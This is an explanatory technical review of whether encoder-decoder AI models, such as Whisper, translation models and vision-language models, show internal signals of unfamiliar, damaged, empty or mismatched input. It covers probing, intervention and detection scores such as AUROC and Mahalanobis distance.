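# Whether AI Models Register Abnormal Input in the Encoder or the Decoder

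## What counts as abnormal input, and how a signal of it is located

Many AI systems that transcribe speech, translate text or describe pictures have two main parts. An encoder turns the input into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder uses those vectors to write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. These systems usually produce an answer even when the input doesn't suit them. Researchers study whether the numbers inside the system differ when the input is unfamiliar, damaged, empty or tampered with. They also study which part first shows a measurable difference, and whether it appears before the decoder writes anything.

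*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) tests Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, on short recordings that contain no speech. Whisper transcribed one clip of a car horn as "the train is coming up". On a collection of 8,732 city sounds, the large version of the model produced text for 76% of the clips, even after its built-in filter for speechless audio was applied. Researchers call fluent output that the input does not support a hallucination. The sentence about the train does not reveal the error, so a warning would have to come from the system's internal states. Either the encoder's vectors for the horn already differed from its vectors for speech, or the difference appeared only in the decoder, while it was choosing words.

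Researchers often describe such differences as things a model senses or knows. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, trained a small classifier on the states of Whisper's encoder and found that it identified a speaker's gender correctly 94.6% of the time. A chat model built on the same encoder was correct 87.8% of the time when they asked it directly. They concluded that "the model knows more than it explicitly shows in its outputs". They had measured a difference between internal states, and in this context words like "sense" and "register" refer only to such a difference and do not imply awareness.

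### From the input to the first word

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper works. The system cuts audio into 30-second segments and converts each into a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, which gives 3,000 columns. The encoder's first layers halve that number, and its remaining layers (32 in the large model) combine information from across the segment to produce 1,500 vectors. The encoder runs once per segment and finishes before the decoder starts. The decoder then predicts each token from the tokens before it and the encoder's vectors. The paper calls the decoder an "audio-conditional language model" because it models which text tends to follow which, with the sound as extra evidence. Even when the audio provides little evidence,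 some continuation is still the most probable.

The decoder gets information about the sound through cross-attention, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, calls encoder-decoder attention. In each decoder layer, every text position produces a query vector, and every encoder vector supplies a key and a value. The layer compares the query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and passes on the weighted average of the values. It repeats this for each new token. Because the weights always sum to one, the layer returns a mixture of encoder vectors even when none of them matches the query well. Translation models of this type work the same way, with a source sentence in place of the sound.

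Most vision-language models, which take in images and text and write text, have a different layout. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard steps. The encoder maps an image to patch vectors u₁ … u_M, one for each small tile of the picture. A connector, usually a couple of layers, maps each uᵢ to a vector vᵢ of the width the language model requires. The question becomes token vectors x₁ … x_N, and the decoder receives the single sequence [v₁ … v_M, x₁ … x_N]. The decoder has no separate channel to the encoder. In Qwen2.5-VL, for example, the patch vectors "are simply put in the context of the language model", like those of any other token (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

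The same encoder can serve both layouts. Whisper's large encoder feeds Whisper's own decoder through cross-attention, and a frozen copy supplies a prefix to the text in Qwen2-Audio, a chat model that accepts sound. Glazer and colleagues ran experiments on both systems. If the two systems treat the same noise differently, the encoder alone cannot explain the difference.

When the decoder is a language model, it works in two stages. *Prorsa* (2026) defines prefill as the stage that processes all prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first output token; generation then adds the remaining tokens one by one. By the end of prefill, before the user has seen any output, the decoder holds a state for every image patch and every word of the question at every layer. Kogilathota and colleagues read their signals at three points that all exist by then: the average of the encoder's vectors, the decoder's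 state at the last image position, and its state at the last position of the question. Some operators run encoding and prefill on different machines. In the arrangement *RServe* (2025) describes, one worker encodes the image and sends the vectors over a network to another worker for prefill.

The boundary between encoder and decoder is not always clear. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model whose connector merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, but features from three different depths of the encoder also go directly into the first three layers of the language model. Probing only the encoder's last layer in such a model misses part of what the decoder receives.

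### Four kinds of abnormal input, and a mismatch

Unfamiliar input, which researchers call out-of-distribution input, has been studied longer than the other kinds. It comes from a different source, or is of a different type, than the data the model learned from. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave a classifier of handwritten digits pictures of printed letters, photographs and random noise. Unfamiliarity comes in degrees, as they found when they took a program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech and ran it on tweets and weblogs. The weblogs, whose prose is closer to a newspaper's, were much harder than the tweets to distinguish from the original text.

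Damaged input has the expected content in degraded form, for example with blur, static, heavy compression or missing words. Empty input is well-formed but lacks the content the task calls for, such as a silent recording, a blank page or a recording of a car horn. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) assembled 301,317 sound files without speech, including silence, and Whisper produced words for 40.3% of them.

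Input with nothing to transcribe can still be familiar to a model, as it is to Whisper. Radford and colleagues kept speechless segments in the training data, though fewer than random sampling would have included, and trained the decoder to output a special no-speech token for them. Street noise is therefore abnormal for the task of transcription but not new to Whisper, and a detector that looks only for novelty could miss it.

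Deliberately altered input is a file that somebody has changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, in order to change the model's output. Good results on accidental damage such as blur carry over poorly to this case, because an attacker who knows about the detector can search for an alteration that keeps its score low.

A mismatch between image and question is a separate category of abnormal input, because each can be normal on its own. An example is a sharp photograph of a dog on a lawn paired with the question "What colour is the cat's collar?" In the usual layout, the encoder processes the image without the question, so it produces the same vectors whatever the user asks and cannot register the mismatch. When the image comes first, the decoder's states at the image positions cannot register it either, because each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.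 The earliest place a signal could appear is in the decoder's states at the question positions, during prefill.

### Readable, predictive, used

A report that some layer contains a signal of abnormal input may involve any of three claims, and each needs its own test.

The weakest claim is that the signal can be read from a given layer. To test this, a researcher records the model's state h at that layer for many normal and abnormal inputs, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. The most common probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum plus a constant, and classifies the input as abnormal when the result exceeds a threshold. If the probe succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, the state contains information that distinguishes normal from abnormal inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that a state can contain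 "leftover" information that later layers never access. It also notes that a probe may fail only because it is too simple.

A signal is predictive if it forecasts a wrong output. The probe's labels now separate inputs that the model gets wrong from inputs that it gets right. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated error prediction and out-of-distribution detection as two problems. The distinction matters for Whisper, which correctly writes nothing for some noise clips and invents a sentence for others. None of these clips contains speech, so a perfect speech detector gives them all the same score. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, therefore trained their probes on noise alone, with hallucinated and correctly rejected clips as the two classes.

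The strongest claim is that the model uses the signal, so that changing the signal changes the output. Only an intervention can test this. Researchers may zero out a component (ablation), replace its state with one recorded on another input (patching), or push the state along a chosen direction while the model runs (steering). When Aparin and colleagues steered the last layers of the large Whisper encoder, the share of noise clips with invented text fell from 87% to 27%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala instead removed a few directions from a decoder layer, and their more cautious variant lowered the share on city sounds from 76% to under 3%. The output therefore depends on both the encoder and the decoder. These results don't show whether either contains a signal of abnormal input that the model fails to use, since the edited directions may just be part of what produces the text.

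An intervention can also reduce hallucinations by breaking the model. In Aparin and colleagues' tests, steering at the first encoder layer of the small Whisper model brought hallucinations on noise below 1%, but it also raised the word error rate on clean, read speech to 124%, which means more errors than there were words. A test of use therefore needs to include a check on normal input.

Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, identifies the disconnect between the probe and the original model as the method's main limitation. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this disconnect for a probe that reads truthfulness from a language model. They split the model's state into thousands of features. Of the 100 features best aligned with the probe's weights, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most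 sensitive. Ablating features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while ablating features that only the probe relied on flipped 6% and ablating random features flipped 1%.

A model can also use information that probes can barely read. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid and then copied internal states between pictures. In the middle layers, copying a state from a shape in a two-shape picture into the same place in a one-shape picture changed the answer from one to two, although probes could barely read the count there. In the last layers, probes read the count from those positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying the states had no effect. The model was small and its pictures artificial, but the experiment is enough to show that a weak probe result does not rule out a layer's involvement.

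### Scoring a detector

Most results in this field are reported as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal input a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half.

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one abnormal and one normal input, in which the detector scores the abnormal input higher. Suppose a detector gives three noise clips the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four speech clips 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The noise clip at 0.9 outscores all four speech clips, and the other two each outscore three, so the noise clip scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs and the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector reached 0.80 at distinguishing tweets from newspaper text, but only 0.61 for weblogs. Aparin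 and colleagues' probes on the large Whisper encoder averaged 0.77 across its layers at predicting which noise clips would yield invented text.

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was on average 91% confident when it labelled random noise as a digit, but it was usually even more confident on real digits, so its confidence score separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90.

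The measure also does not account for how rare abnormal inputs are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution against relying on it alone when the two classes differ greatly in size. If one file in a thousand is abnormal, a detector that catches 80% of abnormal files and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones would flag 80 abnormal files and 4,995 normal ones out of every 100,000. Fewer than 2% of the flagged files would be abnormal, yet the detector's AUROC would be the same if half of all files were abnormal.

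### What the probe may have learned instead

Normal and abnormal examples tend to come from different collections, and a probe can score well by recognising the collection. Glazer and colleagues trained a probe to tell speech from non-speech in Whisper's decoder. They took the speech from three corpora of recorded speakers, and the non-speech from three sound-effect and noise collections plus some generated static. The probe classified every example correctly from layer 10 to layer 28. Speech and static are so different that it may well have learned the intended distinction. But collections also tend to differ in microphones, loudness and file processing, and the design cannot rule out that the probe relied on those differences.

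The worry is well founded for images. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), neural networks identified which of three large web collections a picture came from with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that human experts had scored only 45.4% on this task while a network with just 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, which suggests that the networks were not relying on what the pictures show. They traced much of the effect to image size. The collections differ in native resolution, and shrinking pictures to a common format leaves faint signs of their original size. When they grouped the pictures by content instead, the collections became nearly indistinguishable.

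Probes on language models have the same problem. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts across 18 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test data both included examples from every dataset, and 0.912 when each test dataset was excluded from training. The second figure is still good, but it is roughly 20 times as far from a perfect score of 1, and its test conditions are closer to deployment. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports a starker failure, in which a probe meant to distinguish tests from real requests had learned the prompt's format instead. It classified more than 94% of real requests in benchmark format as tests.

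Retraining that probe on paired data, in which format no longer correlated with context, fixed the problem. The equivalent for damaged input is to use each file twice, once clean and once degraded, so that both classes share a source. Pairing is harder for empty input, because a recording of a car horn has no natural counterpart that contains speech. Where pairing fails, *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends two controls. One is to train the probe on shuffled labels to measure how much it can fit through flexibility alone. The other is to build the best possible classifier from surface differences alone. Only the probe's performance beyond both controls counts as evidence.

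A mismatch between image and question can lead to a similar error. The encoder's vectors cannot depend on the question, so an encoder probe that predicts wrong answers better than chance must be using information in the images alone. It may be detecting images that are hard to describe whatever the question, or images from a benchmark full of trick questions. In the second case, its predictions will fail on other datasets.

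### Where a decoder signal comes from

Reading a signal in the decoder does not show that the decoder computed it. Everything in the decoder's states that concerns the sound or the image arrived through the encoder. Write A for whether the image is abnormal, E for everything that the encoder passes on, Q for the question, and D for the decoder's states during prefill. D is computed from E and Q, so by a basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality,

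I(A; D) ≤ I(A; E, Q),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the question tells nothing further about whether the image is damaged, the right-hand side shrinks to I(A; E): the decoder cannot hold more information about the damage than the encoder handed over. For a mismatch the question matters, Q stays in, and the decoder can register something that the encoder could not. In a design like Qwen3-VL's, E has to include the features that bypass the encoder's last layer.

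Encoder probes often do worse than decoder probes, and the theorem allows this. It limits the information present, whereas a probe measures how much of that information a simple classifier can extract from a finite set of examples. Later layers can gather a pattern spread over many encoder vectors into one direction, where w·h + b is enough to find it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) applies the inequality to the last steps of a language model and likewise notes that comparing a fitted probe with the model's answer does not estimate the information lost between them.

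The usual way of taking readings adds to the imbalance. Glazer and colleagues averaged the encoder's states over time before probing them, and Kogilathota and colleagues averaged the encoder's vectors over the picture. Both took the decoder's state at a single, late position, where attention may already have selected the relevant information. A half-second click in a 30-second recording, or a small smudge in a large photograph, can nearly disappear in an average. A decoder probe may therefore outperform an encoder probe even when the damage would have been clear in a few encoder vectors examined individually. A fairer test would use the same files and labels for both parts, and would let the encoder probe weight positions before summing them.

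## Encoder and decoder scores compared in translation and summarisation

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a closely related experiment on text. The researchers scored the same inputs once from the encoder's states and once from the decoder's, and compared how well each score identified unfamiliar text. They tested summarisation and translation, and the score that worked better was different for each task.

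For summarisation, the researchers fine-tuned PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder model from 2020, on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles with short summaries. For translation, they trained a small transformer on English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a 2015 translation workshop. Both models are now outdated, but their design makes it easy to tell encoder states from decoder states, because cross-attention is the only link between the two parts.

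For unfamiliar input, the researchers gave the summariser articles from other news publishers (CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom), which they call a near shift, and Reddit stories, forum threads and chat dialogues, which they call a far shift. They gave the translator other WMT test sets, noisy Reddit comments, and text from five specialised domains: law, medicine, the Koran, IT and film subtitles.

### From hidden states to a distance

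The encoder's last layer yields one vector hᵢ for each of the L input tokens, and the decoder's last layer yields one vector gᵢ for each of the T output tokens. Ren and colleagues averaged each set:

z = (1/L) Σ hᵢ  and  w = (1/T) Σ gᵢ.

They then fitted a Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, to the z vectors of many training inputs, and another to the w vectors of the matching outputs. The score for a new input is its Mahalanobis distance from the training data,

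MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

which measures how far z lies from the mean in units of the spread in each direction (strictly, this is the distance squared). Apart from a constant, it equals twice the negative log-probability of z under the Gaussian.

The plain distance has a weakness that Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, had traced, mostly in image classifiers. The distance is a sum over hundreds of dimensions. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ in only a few of them, the rest add noise that drowns the difference. Their remedy was to fit a second, background Gaussian to broader data and subtract the distance to it:

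RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z).

This measure, called the relative Mahalanobis distance, raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1.00 on simulated data where the two groups differed in a single dimension. With a pre-trained text model and a benchmark of user requests, it raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92. After the model was fine-tuned on the task, both the relative and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance reached 0.98.

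A two-dimensional example shows what the subtraction does. Both Gaussians are centred at (0,0), with no correlation between the dimensions. The in-domain variances are 4 and 1, and the background variances are 16 and 1. The distance from each Gaussian is then the sum of the squared coordinates, each divided by its variance.

| Point | In-domain distance | Background distance | Relative distance |
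|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | 16/4 = 4 | 16/16 = 1 | 3 |
| (0,4) | 16/1 = 16 | 16/1 = 16 | 0 |

The plain distance ranks the second point as much stranger than the first, and the relative distance reverses the order. A value of 4 in the first dimension is unusual for BBC news but ordinary for general text, so it is evidence that the text comes from somewhere else. A value of 4 in the second dimension is equally rare in BBC news and general text, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. An input that is bizarre by any standard can therefore get an unremarkable relative score, which matters if the aim is to catch damaged input as well as text from another source.

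For the background, Ren and colleagues used C4, a large crawl of web pages, in summarisation and ParaCrawl, a web collection of translated sentences, in translation. For the decoder, unlike the encoder, the in-domain Gaussian came from human-written reference outputs and the background Gaussian from text the model had generated. The researchers wanted the background to include the defects that a model produces on unfamiliar material, so the decoder score measures a mixture of unfamiliar content and bad writing.

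They also trained a logistic-regression classifier, a linear probe of the form w·h + b, to separate in-domain vectors from background ones. They did not train it on the test datasets.

### Output probabilities fail, internal states mostly succeed

The obvious alternative to these scores is perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's uncertainty about its own text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the output tokens, so a low value means that the model assigned those tokens high probabilities on average. The AUROCs for separating each collection from in-domain test data were as follows:

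| Unfamiliar collection | Perplexity | Encoder, relative distance | Decoder, relative distance | Encoder, classifier | Decoder, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Summarisation* | | | | | |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.958 | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| Newsroom | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.982 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Forum threads | 0.800 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
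| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| *Translation* | | | | | |
| WMT news 2014 | 0.570 | 0.798 | 0.786 | 0.864 | 0.822 |
| WMT discussion 2015, development | 0.496 | 0.866 | 0.858 | 0.904 | 0.860 |
| WMT discussion 2015, test | 0.494 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.904 | 0.865 |
| Law | 0.392 | 0.389 | 0.355 | 0.485 | 0.507 |
| Medicine | 0.363 | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.813 | 0.783 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.957 | 0.939 | 0.963 | 0.942 |
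| IT | 0.343 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.928 | 0.890 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.950 | 0.910 |
| Reddit comments | 0.633 | 0.943 | 0.922 | 0.963 | 0.931 |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on CNN/DailyMail, because the summariser was usually more confident on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on the BBC articles it had trained on. A stock sentence can be highly probable whatever the article is about. For a CNN/DailyMail story about a man who fled the police by jumping into a Missouri creek in his underwear, the model's whole summary was "All images are copyrighted." Ren and colleagues report this as a common failure. Averaging perplexity over ten randomly thinned copies of the network raised the score only to 0.497 and took ten times the computation.

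The encoder's and decoder's internal states both separated nearly all the same collections well. The encoder score is available before the decoder writes anything, but the decoder score is an average over the output tokens, so it is available only once the model has finished writing. A decoder AUROC of 0.958 on CNN/DailyMail therefore applies to completed summaries and does not show whether the decoder's states differed at the first word. An operator could use that score to withhold a summary, but only after the model had generated it.

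### Why the better side changed with the task

In summarisation, the decoder's relative distance score did clearly better than the encoder's on the two news collections. In translation, the encoder's score was better by about 0.02 or less on most sets and slightly worse on medical text. Ren and colleagues suggest that the decoder score is more sensitive in summarisation because a summariser's failures, such as repetition or an irrelevant sentence, look very unlike a reference summary.

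The classifier results only partly fit that explanation. On CNN/DailyMail the encoder classifier reached 0.997, against 0.989 for the decoder, so the encoder's average vector already contained nearly all the information needed to recognise the collection, although the relative distance did not capture it. Bad summaries may well explain why the decoder's distance was larger, but the encoder showed that the article was unfamiliar before any summary was generated. On Newsroom, however, the decoder classifier still scored slightly higher.

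In translation, the ranking of the encoder and decoder also depends on the scoring method. With the plain distance, the decoder did better on eight of the nine translation sets, by up to 0.126. The encoder moved ahead only after the background subtraction. With the classifier, the encoder's lead grew to between 0.02 and 0.04 on everything except legal text.

The near-perfect classifier figures may come partly from recognising which dataset a text comes from. CNN/DailyMail differs from XSum not only in content but also in publisher, house style and text left over from web scraping. The phrase "All images are copyrighted" is probably one such leftover.

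Every method failed to flag legal text as unfamiliar, and several scored well below 0.5, which means they rated legal sentences as *more* familiar than the in-domain test sentences. Ren and colleagues counted how many of each set's words and phrases also occurred in the training data. Legal text had the highest overlap in single words (48.8%, against 45.4% for held-out in-domain text) and the second highest overall. The model also translated legal text best, scoring 0.781 on BLEURT, a learned quality score that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.674 for held-out in-domain text. It was therefore wrong to label the legal text unfamiliar, and a monitor that let it through would have done no harm.

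### Later comparisons

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated both tasks with the same types of model. On CNN/DailyMail the pattern held, with the decoder ahead on relative distance (0.934 to the encoder's 0.814) and the encoder slightly ahead with a classifier (0.995 to 0.985). On Newsroom the two classifiers now tied at 0.99. In translation the encoder's lead disappeared. Averaged over eight collections, the encoder scored 0.792 and the decoder 0.791 on relative distance, and the classifiers tied at 0.85. Legal text again scored 0.30 on relative distance in both the encoder and the decoder, and the best of all their methods reached only 0.65 on it.

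One score, for plain decoder distance on CNN/DailyMail, fell from 0.944 in the original study to 0.627 in the replication. The most likely reason is that Ren and colleagues fitted the Gaussian to human-written summaries, whereas Hofmann and colleagues describe fitting theirs to states from the model's own generated output. This suggests that much of the decoder's original advantage on plain distance came from the contrast between human and machine text.

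Hofmann and colleagues were mainly concerned that averaging token vectors can erase an anomaly completely. In their toy example, every normal sequence has one token vector near (1,1) and one near (−1,−1), while every abnormal sequence has one near (−1,1) and one near (1,−1). Both kinds average to about (0,0), so no distance between averages can separate them. Hofmann and colleagues replaced the equal weights 1/L with learned weights proportional to exp(β hᵢ·w), where w is here a learned query vector and β controls how selective the weighting is. Setting β to zero gives the plain average.

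Learned weights raised the encoder's AUROC on CNN/DailyMail from 0.690 for the plain distance to 0.975, with no examples of unfamiliar text in the training data. They also reversed the original ranking, so that the encoder led in summarisation (0.989 against 0.964 on average) and the decoder led in translation (0.774 against 0.748). When the researchers added web text as examples of outliers, the encoder led in both tasks, though by less than 0.01. Across these variants, how the score is computed matters far more than whether it comes from the encoder or the decoder. The translation scores are also modest. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal sentences, the best decoder score trained without outliers still missed 70% of the unfamiliar ones.

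The original comparison was also limited because it used only final layers. *VI-OOD* (2024) tested all 24 layers of RoBERTa-large, a text encoder trained to classify, and found that intermediate layers detected unfamiliar text better than the last one with all four detection methods. If translation and summarisation encoders behave similarly, the encoder figures above are too low.

Output probabilities also look more useful in newer tests. In Hofmann and colleagues' translation tests, perplexity averaged 0.72, within the range of the scores based on decoder states (0.69 to 0.77). On IT text it reached 0.91, where Ren and colleagues had measured 0.34. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a source sentence has few acceptable translations, so uncertainty about the next word is more informative in translation than in summarisation. That explains the difference between tasks but not between the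 two studies. Ren and colleagues' older model was trained for two million steps and the newer one for 100,000. The longer training may have made the older model more confident on all inputs, but neither group tested this.

Perplexity uses only the probability of each chosen word, whereas the score that Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) propose in *RAINPROOF* uses the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. It measures how far these are from uniform at each step and averages the result over the output. They tested it by giving translation models text in a closely related wrong language, for example Catalan to a model for Spanish, which returned one Catalan sentence untranslated. The new score reached 0.95, against 0.92 for a Mahalanobis distance on internal states and 0.78 for sequence likelihood. On shifts of subject, the three figures were 0.85, 0.78 and 0.73. They also criticise the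 distance method for assuming that a model's states form a single Gaussian cloud, which did not hold for the generation models they checked. The failure of perplexity that Ren and colleagues documented therefore does not extend to every score computed from the output layer.

### From unfamiliar input to bad output

In the second half of their study, Ren and colleagues test whether the scores predict output quality. They call the application selective generation, in which the system produces an output only when the predicted quality is good and abstains otherwise. Crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each of four collections on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no association.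 In the table, a positive value means that more normal-looking inputs tended to get better summaries.

| Score | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues | All four pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Encoder, relative distance | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Decoder, relative distance | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
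| Encoder, classifier | −0.022 | −0.061 | 0.028 | 0.106 | 0.233 |
| Decoder, classifier | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |

The encoder distance appears useful in the pooled column because it ranks the collections. Average ratings, rescaled so that 1 is the maximum, fell from 0.70 on XSum to 0.62 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.45 on Reddit and 0.38 on chat, so any score that separates chat dialogues from other text will correlate with quality when the collections are pooled. Within a collection, the encoder distance hardly indicates which articles the model will summarise badly. The decoder distance indicates this moderately well on unfamiliar collections, which makes sense because it is computed from the finished summary. With only 100 ratings per collection, though, the smaller differences may be chance.

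Although the classifiers were the best at detecting CNN/DailyMail, they were the worst predictors of quality in the pooled data. They separated the near collections from XSum almost as sharply as the far ones, even though the model summarised CNN articles nearly as well as BBC ones. The relative distance placed the near collections between XSum and the far collections, in line with the quality of their summaries.

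Perplexity, by contrast, predicts quality best on familiar text and less well as the text gets stranger. Ren and colleagues therefore added the percentile rank of perplexity to the percentile rank of the relative distance. In summarisation, combining perplexity with the decoder distance raised the pooled τ to 0.415, compared with 0.381 for a separate model that checks whether a summary follows from its article. In translation, with BLEURT in place of human ratings, perplexity alone reached 0.286, the encoder distance 0.195 and the two together 0.361. COMET, a separate quality estimator trained on human judgements, reached 0.336. When the researchers discarded translations in order of the combined score, the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles went first. Legal text was correctly among the last to go, even though it had failed as an out-of-distribution set.

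Darrin and colleagues also found that a detector can recognise abnormal input without predicting translation quality. They set each detector to reject about 20% of normal sentences and scored the remaining translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. On text from unfamiliar subjects, the Mahalanobis detector rejected 63% of the sentences, but because it removed good and bad translations alike, average BLEU on the rest was 43.1, compared with 43.3 with no filter. On unfamiliar languages, their own score rejected 83% of the sentences and raised average BLEU from 18.3 to 33.6.

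Neither group altered the internal states, so their results leave open whether the models use these signals.

### When the source text is disturbed

Translation research shows failure more directly, because a small change to a source sentence can make a model produce output unrelated to it. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) distinguishes hallucinations under perturbation, where a slight change such as a misspelling makes quality collapse, from natural hallucinations, which are rare and occur on unaltered text. Researchers can induce the first kind deliberately. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) describes inserting one random token at the start of an English sentence and comparing the Chinese translation with that of the original. Some of the resulting hallucinations are highly repetitive,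 while others are fairly fluent.

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, link hallucinations caused by perturbed input to the theory that networks memorise rare training examples. They trace two kinds that occur without perturbation, text detached from the source and text that loops, to particular patterns of noise in the training data. Yan (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, probed the model's components and found that hallucination often goes with a deficient encoder, especially its word embeddings, and with vulnerable cross-attention. Cross-attention also repaired some of the encoder's errors, so a fault in the encoder's states need not reach the output.

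Abnormal input can also reach only the decoder. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) left the source sentence unchanged and inserted an unknown-word token into the partial translation. The model then hallucinated while largely ignoring the source. No encoder score could have detected this, because the encoder had processed a normal sentence.

If detachment from the source is the immediate failure, cross-attention should show it. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) examined cross-attention in all six decoder layers of a German–English model, using 3,414 translations with human labels. It recorded which source position received the most attention at each output token. This position moves around the sentence in correct translations but stays almost fixed in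 fully detached ones, and a score based on how little it moves separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.957. The score was much weaker at detecting partly detached translations (0.672) and close to chance for repetitive ones (0.508).

The same approach barely transferred to summarisation, where a model can attend to the right words and still misreport them. A related attention score classified summaries as faithful or unfaithful with 57.4% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 72.1% for a supervised checker.

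The timing is more encouraging than that of Ren and colleagues' decoder score. In correct translations, attention shifted rapidly across the source during about the first quarter of the output. Hallucinated translations lacked this phase, and their average attention was already concentrated at the first decoding step. Onyshchuk and colleagues therefore suggest that a detector could flag a hallucination early in the output. However, their AUROCs, including the 0.957, use attention from the whole translation, and detection performance at the first word has not been measured.

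## What image encoders register about unfamiliar and damaged images

Researchers can test an image encoder on its own because many encoders are available as separate, pretrained models. They feed in an image, record the output vector z, and compute an anomaly score from z. No decoder runs, so any difference the score detects is already present in z.

Three encoders recur in this work. OpenAI's CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, trained together on captioned web images so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Meta's DINOv2 learned from pictures alone, partly by matching altered views of the same picture. ResNet-50 is an older network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection.

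### Three scores from one vector

The simplest score is a distance to known examples. A researcher encodes a collection of normal images and measures how far z lies from its k-th nearest neighbour z₍ₖ₎ among them:

s(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

A large value means that few normal images have similar vectors. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this score does not assume that the normal vectors follow a single Gaussian distribution.

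CLIP-type models also allow a comparison with words. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, analyse a version in which the text encoder turns the K known categories into vectors c₁ … c_K, using phrases like "a photo of a dog", and turns M further phrases such as "an unrelated object" into c_{K+1} … c_{K+M}. If sᵢ is the cosine similarity between z and cᵢ, the score is

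S(z) = max_{i≤K} exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ_{i=1}^{K+M} exp(sᵢ/τ),

where τ sets how sharply the score favours the best match. A low value marks the image as unfamiliar.

Suppose there are two categories and one extra phrase, and τ is 0.1. A familiar image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 to the categories and 0.22 to the extra phrase, and an unfamiliar one has 0.22, 0.20 and 0.27. Without the extra phrase, the familiar image scores 0.73 and the unfamiliar one scores 0.55. Adding the phrase lowers the scores to 0.55 and 0.29, so the familiar image scores almost twice as high as the unfamiliar one instead of a third higher.

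The third option is a density model, which estimates how probable z is among normal vectors. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, trains diffusion models for this purpose. Such a model learns smooth paths that carry normal vectors to plain Gaussian noise, and the log-density of z follows from its path:

log p(z) = log p_T(z_T) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·f(z_t, t) dt.

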